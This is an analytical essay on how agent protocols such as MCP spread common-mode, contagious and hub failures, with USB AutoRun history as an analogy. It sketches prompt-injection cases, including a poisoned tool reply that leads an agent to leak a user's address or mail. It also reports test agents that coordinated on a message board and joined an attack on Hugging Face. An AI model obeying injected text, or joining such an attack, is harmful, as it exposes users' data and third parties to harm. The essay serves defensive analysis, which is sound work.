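# How interoperability standards shape the spread of failures across AI agent ecosystems

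## What agent interoperability standards fix and what they leave open

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions as well as writing text. It might search a folder, query a database or send an email, then read the result and go on to the next step. To do this, it needs connections to other software. An interoperability standard is a published agreement on formats and behaviour that lets independently built systems work together, and several now exist for agents. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data.

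A shared standard can also spread mistakes. Many thousands of products follow the same standard, most of them through the same few code libraries, so an error or omission in either the standard or the libraries can appear in all of them at once. Corrections can spread the same way. How far a failure spreads depends partly on what the standard requires, recommends and leaves out.

### From N×M connections to N+M

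*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency, uses a travel assistant as its example. Given a prompt of a few words, the assistant works out where the user is, finds the nearest international airport, looks up visa rules, recommends flights and compiles an itinerary. Different organisations run most of the services it uses, and each service has its own interface.

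Suppose each of N applications needs to use each of M tools. Without a standard, every pair needs its own connector, for a total of N×M. With 20 applications and 500 tools, that is 10,000 connectors. If everyone adopts one standard, each application and each tool implements it once, for a total of N+M, or 520 implementations. Adding a tool then takes one implementation instead of 20 connectors.

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) argued that every new data source needed its own custom implementation, and that a single protocol (MCP) could replace them. According to *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security by Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), developers first wrote the connecting code by hand, then used plugin systems such as OpenAI's, which standardised tool definitions but locked developers into one vendor's models. MCP removed that dependence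 on a single vendor. The MCP specification acknowledges that its designers took some of the idea from the Language Server Protocol, which had already standardised how code editors support programming languages.

One example of this saving is PostHog, an analytics software company that serves many clients through one MCP server. PostHog publishes figures on which clients call the server. In one week of autumn 2026, its *MCP leaderboard* listed fifteen entries, led by the coding agent Claude Code at 32.0%, OpenAI at 17.6% and the code editor Cursor at 10.0%.

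With N applications and M tools, a standard reduces the number of connectors developers must write from N×M to N+M. All N×M pairs can still run together, though, and nobody needs to have written code for any particular pair or even looked at it. Custom connectors took a lot of work, but they forced a developer to think about one application and one tool together.

### One tool call, step by step

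MCP divides the work among three kinds of software. The host is the AI application, such as a desktop assistant or a code editor. The server is a program that offers tools or data. The client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's own overview, uses the editor Visual Studio Code as an example: it creates one client when it connects to a server for the error-tracking service Sentry, and another when it connects to a second server.

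Suppose a user asks an assistant about the weather in New York. The client has already sent the weather server a `tools/list` request, and the server has replied with the tools it offers. In the example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the reply contains a tool named `get_weather`, a sentence saying that it gets current weather information for a location, and a schema with one required input, a city name or zip code. Together these make up the tool description, the text a server supplies to explain to a model what a tool does and how to call it. The host combines the descriptions from all connected servers into one list available to the model.

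The model reads the question and the list of tools, then produces a request to use `get_weather` with the location "New York". The model cannot contact the server directly. The host intercepts the request and can ask the user for permission before the client sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and the location. The server returns a short text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The host passes this text to the model, which writes the answer.

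The Model Context Protocol (MCP) transport rules set out two ways for these messages to travel. With stdio (standard input and output), the client launches the server as a subprocess on the user's own machine, and the two exchange lines of text. With Streamable HTTP, the server runs as an independent process, often on a remote machine and for many clients at once, and the client sends each message as a separate web request. The content of the messages is the same either way. Until July 2026, a client using HTTP had to open a session before it could call a tool. In *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, MCP's lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), describe the current version, in which every request carries all the information the server needs to process it.

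The Model Context Protocol puts most of the responsibility for safety on the host. According to its *Architecture* (2026), servers should be extremely easy to build, while the host enforces security policy and obtains consent. Servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. This isolation is sensible but incomplete, because text from all of the servers still ends up together in the model's context.

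### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent treats it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results as one body of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and information. Suppose the weather server's reply had a second line after the temperature, telling the assistant to look up the user's home address and include it in the next request. A susceptible model might comply, and every message in the exchange would still be valid MCP.

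Gaire and colleagues note that attackers can hide such instructions in documents, emails or tool outputs. Tool descriptions can carry them too. Servers are also supplying more text. Since November 2026 they have been able to publish "skills", which are guidance on how to carry out longer jobs, to Anthropic's Claude alongside their tools. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) presents skills as convenient because they update with the server and users have nothing to install. They are convenient, but this also means that guidance the model follows can change without the user doing anything.

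According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, a single injected instruction can make an agent with unrestrained command-line access leak data, whether the tool came through MCP or was part of the host. MCP therefore did not create this problem, but according to the post it does make tools easier to combine. Users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so the risk depends on the whole session and cannot be judged from any single server. A weather server that returns a poisoned reply can do little by itself, but if the session also includes a tool that reads the user's mail and another that posts to the web, the reply could lead the agent to publish private mail. Such combinations take little work to set up because each agent and each tool only has to implement MCP once.

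### What MUST and SHOULD commit anyone to

A specification is the text of a standard, as distinct from the software that implements it. A few capitalised words show how binding each provision is. MUST marks an obligation, and software that ignores it does not conform. SHOULD marks a recommendation, which conforming software may depart from for a good reason. MAY marks an option. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification takes these meanings from BCP 14, a document of the internet's main standards body, and applies them only where the words appear in capitals.

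A host can run tools without asking the user and still conform to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The specification's overview states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but "must" is in lower case, so it has only its everyday meaning and does not mark a formal requirement. The corresponding rule on the MCP page about tools is capitalised but weaker, stating that there SHOULD always be a human able to deny a tool call. The overview also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

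The NSA fairly calls the design "flexible and underspecified", but stricter wording would not fix everything. Clients MUST already treat a tool's annotations (labels describing its behaviour) as untrusted unless the server is trusted, yet no message between client and server shows whether they do. Nor does a `tools/call` request show whether a person approved it or the host sent it automatically. An agent may also make many calls for one request, and a user who has to approve each of them will soon stop reading the prompts.

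### Four places for the same weakness

If a developer runs the weather server on a laptop over HTTP, one way an outsider can send it commands is DNS rebinding. The developer visits a malicious website, and the attacker switches the site's domain name to point at the laptop's internal address, so the browser lets the page talk to the local server as if it were part of the site. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* contains three rules against unwanted access. Servers MUST check the Origin header, where the browser names the site behind a request. When running locally, they SHOULD accept connections only from the same machine. They SHOULD also authenticate all connections by verifying who is making them.

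The weakness may lie in the specification. Authentication is recommended (a SHOULD) but not required, so a weather server that answers anyone who can reach it may still conform. The Origin check doesn't prevent this, because servers are required to reject an invalid header, and a program other than a browser can leave the header out. Developers who follow the specification can therefore all build servers with the same vulnerability.

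Or the specification's text may be sound and the flaw may be in the **reference SDK**. An SDK (software development kit) is a code library, and the reference SDKs are the official ones that most developers use to implement MCP. According to the project's overview, they hide many concerns from developers. If such a library shipped with the Origin check switched off, every server built on it would violate a MUST requirement unless its developer had turned the check on. Developers who left it off would have made no error except accepting the default setting.

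A flaw can also be limited to an **individual implementation**. One team might write its own Origin check that accepts any address containing a trusted name. The flaw would then affect only that team's product and its users. The NSA describes a real case in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, which accepted unverified input that let attackers run code through it until version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

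That leaves **deployment**, the way somebody installs and uses the software. An operator might open a sound weather server to the whole office network without authentication. The NSA describes a subtler case, in which an organisation deploys a trivial weather server without restrictions and later repurposes it to handle sensitive data, such as information about the people or assets at a location. The lack of restrictions, tolerable when the server only handled weather, then becomes dangerous.

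The NSA's grouping of design, implementation and practices has no separate category for SDKs. They should have one because, although they have bugs and defaults like other software, their reach is closer to that of the specification. The layers also change at different times. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, four of the official SDKs already supported the July 2026 version when it became final, but products that had relied on sessions still needed migration work.

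### A2A and AGENTS.md

Two other standards cover different connections. A2A (Agent2Agent) standardises messages between agents, so that an agent can hand a task to one built by another company. Gaire and colleagues place A2A, which handles coordination, in a layer above MCP, which handles tool use. AGENTS.md is a convention for a plain text file in a software project that tells coding agents how to work there, for instance which tests to run. The Agentic AI Foundation lists it with MCP among its flagship projects. Agents are supposed to follow the file, so anyone who can edit it can instruct them.

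### How widely developers use MCP

The usual measure of adoption is downloads of the official MCP SDKs. In July 2026 there were over 400 million a month, four times the level at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). By late November there had been more than 700 million in 30 days, compared with just over 90 million a year earlier. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) puts the total since launch at 5 billion, including more than 4.5 billion in the past year. Its chart covers the Python, TypeScript, C#, Rust and Ruby libraries, with gaps in the monthly data for C# and Rust.

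Download counts don't show how many users or products a library has. They can overstate use because automated build systems may fetch the same library on every run, and other packages pull it in as a component. They can also understate it, since a company can install a remote server once and serve a million people from it. Tool calls come closer to measuring actual use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August 2026, though the foundation gives no starting figure and one request often produces several calls.

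Counts of MCP servers are even rougher. The market-tracking site AgentMarketIndex listed 78,140 servers in early December 2026 but could read install counts for only 24,806 of them, according to its *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*. Ten listings accounted for about 65% of the installs it measured. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* cautions that public directories also miss the servers that companies run internally.

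To trace a flaw, it would be more useful to know which version each product runs and which protections its operator has switched on. PostHog charts the specification version behind calls to its own server, but the download totals for the whole ecosystem show neither versions in use nor protections.

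## Three ways a shared standard spreads failure

Suppose 200 companies that run agents over MCP all leak customer data in the same week. They may all have installed a library with the same vulnerability. One company's agent may have passed a malicious instruction to another company's agent, which passed it on in turn. Or all 200 may have relied on one login service that an intruder took over. These failures look much the same from outside, but they need different fixes.

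The three differ in what would have prevented the damage. In a common-mode failure, systems A and B fail because both contain the same flaw, so B would have failed even if A had not. In contagion, A's failure causes B's through a connection between them, so cutting the connection in time would have saved B. In a hub failure, A and B both depend on a third-party service that fails. A and B may both be free of flaws, and either would have kept working if it had a substitute for the service.

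### Common-mode failure

It can be hard to tell whether several products share a flaw or their developers made similar mistakes. The security company OX Security ran its own commands on six live platforms and reported at least ten serious vulnerabilities, all of which it traced to one flaw in the way MCP launches local servers over stdio. Anthropic answered that this behaviour is by design and that developers are responsible for making input safe, which would mean that several teams each left out a check.

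A practical test for a common-mode failure is whether a single upstream change would have protected all of the products. OX suggests that the official SDKs could accept only commands on an approved list. If that would have stopped the attacks, the failure was common-mode, regardless of who is to blame. OX sells a product that detects these configurations, so it has an interest in attributing the attacks to a single cause, but anyone can apply the test.

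A shared flaw need not make failures more frequent on average. It makes them cluster. Suppose each of n systems fails with probability p in a given month, and let r be the correlation between the failures of any two systems: 0 if the failures are unrelated, 1 if the two always fail or survive together. The expected number of failures is np whatever the value of r. The variance, which measures how far the number strays from that average, is

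np(1−p)[1+(n−1)r]

The part outside the square brackets is the variance for independent systems. The rest comes from pairing each system with the n−1 others, as each pairing adds r × p(1−p).

If 1,000 systems each have a 1% chance of failing in a given month, the mean is 10 failures a month. With r=0, the variance is 9.9 and the standard deviation (its square root) is about 3, so almost every month has fewer than 20 failures. With r=1, the variance is 9,900 and the standard deviation is about 99. No systems fail in 99 months out of 100, and all 1,000 fail in the other. Even a correlation of 0.01, which nobody would notice by watching two systems, raises the standard deviation to about 10, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 32.

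The formula assumes that every system has the same p and every pair the same r. Real products fall into clusters that use the same library or version, so r is high within a cluster and low between clusters.

Insurers and banks face the same problem when they pool risks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates how much capital a firm would need to hold against losses caused by its agents. A single agent requires $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each requires only $153, because they rarely fail together. If all 256 share one base model, each requires $782. Adding agents to that fleet would not lower this amount much, because the shared risk remains however many agents there are. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) finds that a similar shared risk remains among language-model agents in financial markets.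 Both papers study shared models, so their figures do not provide an estimate of r for a shared protocol.

The best evidence for MCP itself is *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026), which confirmed 24 vulnerabilities disclosed up to February 2026. Eleven were in servers, eight in clients and five in SDKs. Only three involved gaps in the protocol. Two of these allowed DNS rebinding, and the third let a specially written address pattern tie up the TypeScript SDK. Most of the recorded flaws therefore belonged to particular products. But the count gives a flaw in an obscure server the same weight as one in a library that thousands of products use, so it is a poor guide to how many systems each flaw reached.

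Developers who share no code can also make the same mistake because they follow the same design. In 18 of the 24 listed cases, the software failed to check its input properly, and He and colleagues connect this with the way MCP encourages developers to offer powerful operations as tools.

### Contagion

Epidemiologists describe contagion with a reproduction number, R, the average number of others that one infected individual goes on to infect. For agents that meet over a shared protocol, a simple version is

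R = contacts × share that speak the protocol × chance of transmission

Suppose an infected agent contacts five others before someone cleans it up, and each contact that uses the protocol has a 25% chance of being infected. If 30% of agents use the protocol, each infection causes an average of R = 5 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.375 more, so the outbreak dies out after reaching about 1.6 agents on average, including the first. If all agents use it, R is 1.25 and the outbreak can grow. R reaches the threshold of 1 when 80% of agents use the protocol. A protocol could therefore grow from 10% of agents to 75% without any outbreak sustaining itself, and that good record would be a poor guide to what happens above 80%.

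An outbreak with R=1.25 does not reach everyone, because more and more contacts are with agents that are already infected. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured this effect in populations of language-model agents, where R dropped below 1 as uninfected agents ran out. In a large population, the fraction z eventually infected satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz), where e^(−Rz) is the chance that an agent escapes every infectious contact. For R=1.25, z is about 37%. Many outbreaks die out before reaching that level. If each infected agent makes exactly five contacts, an outbreak that starts from one agent has about a 45% chance of taking off.

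These figures assume that agents mix evenly, have equal numbers of contacts and are equally susceptible, that nobody installs a fix during the outbreak, and that cleaned agents cannot be reinfected. The results depend heavily on these assumptions. *AgentWorm* (2026), which allows reinfection and assumes operators clear only 5% of infections per cycle, projects an R of 21 to 32 from the same five contacts. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) use much the same formula as the one above, multiplying the number of handoffs an infected agent makes by the chance that a recipient complies. They caution that R must be measured in a deployed system because a test of one handoff cannot establish it.

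The assumption that agents mix evenly is probably the least realistic of these. The average could still be five contacts if 90% of agents had two and the other 10% had 32. If the busy agents also received contacts in proportion, 64% of all contacts would land on them. A newly infected agent would then have about 21 contacts on average, and R at a 30% share would be about 1.6 instead of 0.375, so an outbreak that was bound to die out could now grow. The busy agents are easy to single out, though, and protecting only them would bring R down to about 0.05. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found a similar imbalance among agents infected in the earlier part of its runs, where 43% infected nobody and the top 20% caused 62% of the onward infections.

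A case from 2026 shows how hard contagion can be to identify. OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a difficult hacking test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another on a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wu and colleagues point out that the agents could have reached the board because one told another, because they had similar instructions, or because each discovered it separately. Their convergence on the board is consistent with all three explanations, so it isn't enough to establish contagion.

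An experiment could test whether a common cause brought the agents to the same board. A second set of agents would get the same test and the same instructions, but with every channel between them blocked. If they still converged on the same board, a common cause would explain their arrival. Contagion is a more plausible explanation for what happened afterwards, and may have recruited the agents to the attack, since agents on the board were assigning work to one another.

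### Hub failure

When a hub service fails, it harms every system that depends on it and has no fallback, so counting the systems harmed doesn't require a model of how failures spread from one system to another. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) accordingly lists dependence on a few cloud and model providers as one systemic risk and correlated behaviour among agents as another.

Hub failures and common-mode failures are easy to confuse when they involve model providers. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. They warn of single points of failure through price changes, outages and safety regressions. An outage at a provider's data centre is a hub failure, because a company running its own copy of the same model would be unaffected. If the model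 tends to follow instructions hidden in invoices, that is a common-mode failure, because the company's own copy would have the same flaw and a backup data centre would not help.

A safety regression is harder to classify. The provider replaces the model behind everyone's agents with a version that is easier to fool. All the agents then have the same weakness, as in a common-mode failure. But a company that had kept its own copy of the old version would have avoided the problem, so by the definition above this is a hub failure, and being able to stay on an earlier version is a defence against it.

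A standard can create a hub by making it easy for many clients to depend on one hosted server, as PostHog's clients do. Popularity alone does not make the standard's publisher a hub, since an MCP server on a user's laptop keeps running if the organisation that publishes the specification goes offline. The standard also makes it easier to leave a hosted server, because a replacement can offer similar tools over the same protocol. Overall, it could therefore make hub failures more or less harmful.

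### The monoculture argument

The mechanisms can also strengthen one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that agents built on the same model tend to have the same blind spots, which makes them worse at catching one another's errors. In the formula for R, a common flaw raises the chance of transmission. Security specialists have argued about this combination for more than twenty years under the name "monoculture", a term from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field of identical plants. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) quotes a 2002 letter in which two biologists wrote that the uniformity that helps computers communicate also increases the risk of contagion.

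The best-known statement of the argument is by Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, and its target was Microsoft Windows. It runs as follows:

1. Modern societies cannot function without networked computers.
2. Nearly all the computers in users' hands run one operating system, so they have the same vulnerabilities.
3. An attack that works on one of them will therefore work on the next, and can cascade from machine to machine.
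4. Spare machines protect against random faults but not against a cascade, because the spares have the same vulnerabilities.
5. Only diversity limits a cascade, so governments should insist on it where failure would be intolerable.

Geer and colleagues' argument is mostly about contagion, and its examples are Nimda and Slammer, two worms that spread rapidly between Windows machines. They worried less about hubs because they thought a society could identify its few indispensable computers and concentrate its protection there.

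*CyberInsecurity* proposed a 50% limit on any operating system's share of a critical industry, together with "standards-based interoperability". Microsoft would publish its interfaces so that competing products could replace its own. The paper treats shared standards as part of the solution because many different programs can implement the same interface. This applies only partly to MCP, because most programs that implement it use the same few SDKs.

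The formulas give a rough estimate of the effect of a 50% limit. If the 1,000 systems are divided into two groups of 500 with unrelated flaws, and each group fails all together or not at all, then at most 500 systems fail in a month, except in the rare month when both groups fail. But the standard deviation falls only from 99 to 70, and reducing it to 10 would take a hundred groups. The limit works better against contagion, since halving the share of systems that use a protocol halves R, from 1.25 to 0.625. But agents with different protocols cannot communicate without a translator, whereas people with different operating systems can still exchange email. Limiting a protocol's share would therefore remove much of the reason for having a shared protocol.

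Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *CyberInsecurity*, came to a similar view of that paper seven years later. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he wrote that two varieties are little better than one. He also observed that the Storm worm had reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with identical software still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates. So r is well below 1 even in a monoculture. Diversity also takes money and expertise that an organisation could use to secure one system properly.

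*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) went further and defended monoculture, provided that it came with automated diversity. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), a workshop report for the US Air Force, gives the reasoning by separating three kinds of attack. Configuration attacks exploit bad settings. The workshop's participants believed these were the most common, and a single setup locked down by experts defends well against them. Technology attacks exploit programming errors, and monoculture makes these worse. The proposed remedy was automated diversity, such as arranging a program's memory differently on each machine, so that an exploit written for one copy only crashes another. Trust attacks start from one compromised machine and abuse the trust its neighbours place in it. Diversity helps the attacker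 here, because a network with many kinds of machine offers many ways in and the attacker needs only one.

This reply works well for operating systems but is weaker for agent standards. The workshop report itself calls standards a form of monoculture and concedes that automated diversity cannot defend against a flaw in what an interface means. Prompt injection is such a flaw, because a poisoned tool description means the same thing however the host arranges its memory. The point about trust still applies to agents, because one bad server in an agent's session can misuse the tools that the others provide.

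Both sides of this debate were concerned with attacks. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even when nothing has gone wrong. In their model, two firms take turns hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, along with any mistake in it, whereas a separate ranking would have assessed the candidates independently. Under two conditions on how the rankings err, they prove that for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt, even though the two hires together would be better if neither did.

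The theorem does not transfer directly to MCP. The firms in the model compete for the same candidates and gain nothing from using the same method, whereas an MCP server becomes more useful as more hosts support MCP. Even in hiring, the danger may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. But the gap between private and collective interest does carry over. A company deciding whether to adopt a standard has good reason to consider its own chance of failure, p, but little reason to consider r, because the harm from r falls mostly on others.

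### Scrutiny, fixes and the custom alternative

Defenders of standards can reply that a shared standard receives far more inspection than thousands of private connectors would. Geer and colleagues accepted a similar point, noting that modules which must work with other people's code get more attention to security than modules meant to work only with trusted code. Staufer and colleagues also see one advantage in the concentration of models, since evaluators have only a handful to study.

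Attackers also study popular standards, because a single flaw can expose many systems. Prominence hasn't prevented basic mistakes either. Three of the critical vulnerabilities that He and colleagues list were in Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. One arose because the server passed arguments to Git without checking them, which could let an attacker run commands on the developer's machine. Anthropic has fixed that flaw. The number of known flaws doesn't show whether scrutiny makes a standard safer, because inspection raises that number. A private connector with no known flaws may never have been examined.

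A standard also helps fixes reach every product. One correction to an SDK can protect everyone who installs it, while 10,000 custom connectors might need 10,000 repairs. A faulty correction would reach the same users. The benefit depends on people installing the correction, and when Slammer struck, the patch for the vulnerability it exploited was already six months old. It also depends on the maintainers agreeing that a fix is needed. When Anthropic declined to change how MCP launches local servers, the decision applied to every product that relied on that behaviour, unless its developers added a safeguard.

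The strongest objection is that the custom code a standard replaces may have been worse. MCP itself provides some evidence for this. According to *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025), MCP has no built-in way to guarantee that messages are genuine and private, so server developers frequently write their own cryptography, which is easy to get wrong. If a gap in the standard leads to such error-prone code, wholly custom connectors would presumably contain much more of it. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) provides evidence against the objection. It found that attacks succeeded twice as often through MCP as through equivalent direct integrations, but it compared average success rates and did not measure whether failures were correlated.

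Suppose the objection is right and custom connectors fail three times as often as standardised ones, at 3% a month against 1%, but independently. A thousand custom connectors produce about 30 failures a month and practically never more than 60. A thousand standardised ones average 10, but in the extreme case of r=1 they all fail together one month in a hundred. If a failure does the same harm alone or alongside others, the standard does a third as much harm on average. But 1,000 simultaneous failures may overwhelm repair staff and leave customers without alternatives, so that each does much more harm than it would alone. If each does more than three times as much, the custom connectors do less harm on average, despite failing more often.

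### A comparison that would settle it

The debate has gone on so long partly because nobody has agreed on what to measure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that there is no specific threshold at which an organisation's technology becomes a monoculture. It would be more useful to estimate p, r and R directly while varying only the method of connection.

That would take three groups of agents with the same models, tools and tasks. One group would use MCP through the official SDKs, another would use MCP through libraries that separate teams had written from the specification alone, and the third would use custom connectors, also from separate teams. Attackers would have the same resources against each group and could reuse whatever they learned, since a monoculture is supposed to make reuse easy. The researchers would record how often systems failed, how often they failed together,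 how far an infection spread from a single agent, and how long repairs took.

Measuring r would be the hard part, because joint failures are rare. If each system has a 1% chance of failing in a month, two independent systems both fail in one month out of 10,000. With r=0.1, both fail in about one month out of 900, which is eleven times as often. Testing more systems helps less than one might expect, because a single flaw that disables 1,000 of them counts as only one data point. A reliable estimate needs data on many separate flaws, which outside the laboratory requires incident records that state the SDK, version and settings of every affected product.

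The result would also help determine the remedy. If failures clustered among agents using the official SDKs but not among those using independently written libraries, it would make sense to keep the standard and fund more libraries. If failures clustered in both MCP groups but not among the custom connectors, the fault would lie in the specification, and new libraries would not fix it.

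## Automatic execution as a default: from USB AutoRun to agent start-up

Products can share a weakness without a programming error if they share an unsafe default. A default is what a system does when nobody has chosen otherwise, and it is unsafe if it exposes people to a danger that another setting would have avoided. Automatic execution is an old example. Software finds a program or a file of instructions and acts on it without the user's approval.

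Unsafe defaults, bugs and design flaws are different problems and need different repairs. Changing an unsafe default takes away a convenience for some people, but they can usually switch it back on. Fixing a bug, where software does something its developers did not intend, removes no feature that anyone wanted. Fixing a design flaw, where software works as intended but trusts something an attacker can fake, requires a new design that older products may not work with.

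A feature that works as documented does not trigger a software company's routines for fixing bugs. In February 2011 Microsoft restricted AutoRun, a Windows feature that started programs from discs and USB sticks. It called the change a "non-security update", even though it came out with that month's security bulletins. *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update* (Shostack, 2011) explains that Microsoft kept the term "security update" for fixes to vulnerabilities, meaning accidental behaviour that lets someone break a system's security, and AutoRun was deliberate.

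### From CDs to USB sticks

When someone inserted a CD, Windows checked it for a text file called autorun.inf, which named a program to start. According to Microsoft's *AutoRun changes in Windows 7* (2009), many companies used this to launch their installers. A customer with a new printer could insert the disc and follow the on-screen instructions without finding the installer themselves.

AutoRun was fairly safe for CDs because the manufacturer pressed the disc, and malware on the customer's computer could not write itself onto it. Microsoft's *Changes in Windows to meet changes in threat landscape* (2009) gives that as the reason for leaving AutoRun on for discs. The same feature also worked on USB sticks, which any infected computer could write to and which people carry between computers. Malware could copy itself to a stick and add an autorun.inf file naming the copy, so that the next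 computer ran it and infected further sticks.

Some infections required a click. US-CERT's *Microsoft Windows Does Not Disable AutoRun Properly*, an alert from the US government's computer emergency team, lists three triggers: connecting the device, clicking its icon, and choosing an option from AutoPlay, the menu Windows shows when someone connects a drive. *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* (Faulhaber, Lambert and colleagues, 2011) describes malware that added its own entry to this menu, labelled "Open folder to view files". The label described a harmless action, but selecting the entry installed the malware.

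Schouwenberg (2009), in *To run or not to run?*, reported a huge increase during 2008 in malware that used AutoRun. Until then, mainly Chinese malware aimed at online games had used the technique. Schouwenberg compared the situation to the spread of viruses on floppy disks some 15 years earlier.

Conficker was the best-known of the new worms. It spread by exploiting a vulnerability in Windows, by guessing passwords, and through AutoRun on both USB sticks and shared network drives. Microsoft had patched the vulnerability in October 2008, but the patch did not change AutoRun, so a fully patched computer could still catch the worm from a colleague's USB stick.

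Even switching AutoRun off did not always work. US-CERT warned in January 2009 that a setting meant to disable it on every type of drive still let a program run when the user clicked the drive's icon. Until Microsoft fixed this bug in an update, users who had turned AutoRun off were still partly exposed to it.

### Why the restriction took 22 months

In April 2009 Microsoft announced that Windows 7 would no longer offer to run programs from USB sticks. That November it published the same change for older versions of Windows, but only in its Download Center, where users had to find it themselves. In February 2011 it moved the update to Windows Update, which delivers updates to ordinary users. More than 500 million computers installed it within months, according to Faulhaber and colleagues.

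Microsoft delayed the change largely for the benefit of other companies. Some makers of USB drives relied on AutoRun to start their own software, and Shostack recalls they raised concerns about losing it. In The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011), a Microsoft manager said the company had waited until the industry agreed it was time. Microsoft also published a tool that restored the old behaviour for customers who wanted it.

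The February 2011 release delivered an update that anyone could have installed 15 months earlier, but it changed the outcome for people who did nothing. That makes it an unusually good test of how much a default matters.

### Infections before and after

Microsoft measured the effect with its Malicious Software Removal Tool, a free program that ran on more than 600 million computers a month. Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reports that infections per scanned computer were 59% lower on Windows XP and 74% lower on Vista in May 2011 than in 2010. Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011) breaks down the declines since January by service pack, a bundle of updates that marks a new release of the same Windows version. Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade* reports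 little change on Windows 7, which already had the restriction. The table adds Faulhaber and colleagues' figures for Rimecud, a worm that used AutoRun heavily.

| Windows version | Infections by AutoRun malware, January to May 2011 | Change in Rimecud infections per 1,000 computers scanned |
|---|---|---|
| XP Service Pack 3 | down 62% | −2.7 |
| Vista Service Pack 1 | down 68% | −1.3 |
| Vista Service Pack 2 | down 82% | −2.2 |
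| Windows 7 (already restricted) | little change | −0.1 |

The comparison with Windows 7 is the strongest evidence that the update worked. If the malware had declined for an unrelated reason, such as its creators losing interest, infections should have fallen on Windows 7 as well. But Windows 7 had a lower infection rate to begin with. *Breaking up the Romance between Malware and Autorun* (Stewart, 2011) reported that 13% of XP users and 9% of Windows 7 users with Microsoft's antivirus software encountered this malware in an average month of 2010. XP users were still nearly ten times as likely to be infected, a figure that eWeek's *Microsoft Windows Update Targets AutoRun Worms* also gives. The drop of 0.1 per 1,000 on Windows 7 may therefore not be so small relative to its starting rate.

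Other things could have contributed to the fall. The Register reports that infections dropped from about 1.8 million in June 2010 to just over 400,000 in May 2011. The update cannot explain all of that decline because the peak came eight months before the release, so the figures that start in January are a better guide. The data also count infections by families of malware known to use AutoRun, most of which had other ways to spread. Shostack avoided the phrase "infected because of AutoRun" because Microsoft did not know how each computer had caught its malware. Windows Update also distributed the removal tool, so the computers in the data were mostly those that received the AutoRun update, and the fall across all Windows computers was presumably smaller.

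One finding suggests that the update did more good than the comparison between XP and Windows 7 shows. Attempted infections also fell on computers already protected by antivirus software, which Microsoft's Holly Stewart, quoted by Computerworld, compared to a reduction in "secondhand smoke". The formula for contagion shows how this could happen. If each infected computer infects 1.5 others through USB sticks, and 60% of computers stop running programs from sticks, the average falls to 0.6 and the worm dies out, even among the 40% that changed nothing. Windows 7 computers would also have benefited, so the comparison would understate the update's effect.

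It is hard to say how large this benefit was. The antivirus figures in Faulhaber and colleagues, which include blocked infection attempts, show detections of generic AutoRun worms falling only from 3.72 million to 3.68 million between the first and second quarters of 2011. The update came during the first quarter, and a growing number of antivirus users would have pushed the count up. Still, many infected sticks evidently remained in circulation. The update probably caused much of the fall in infections, mostly by making those sticks harmless to updated computers.

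The same report attributes 43% of the infections it analysed to AutoRun, a default setting, and about 6% to the exploitation of software vulnerabilities, which suggests that defaults can matter more than bugs. These shares are rough because, when a worm had several ways to spread, the analysts divided its infections equally among them. Half of all Conficker infections therefore count towards AutoRun, whether or not a USB stick or network drive was involved. The gap is wide enough that a more accurate division would probably not close it.

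### BadUSB and the limits of a safer default

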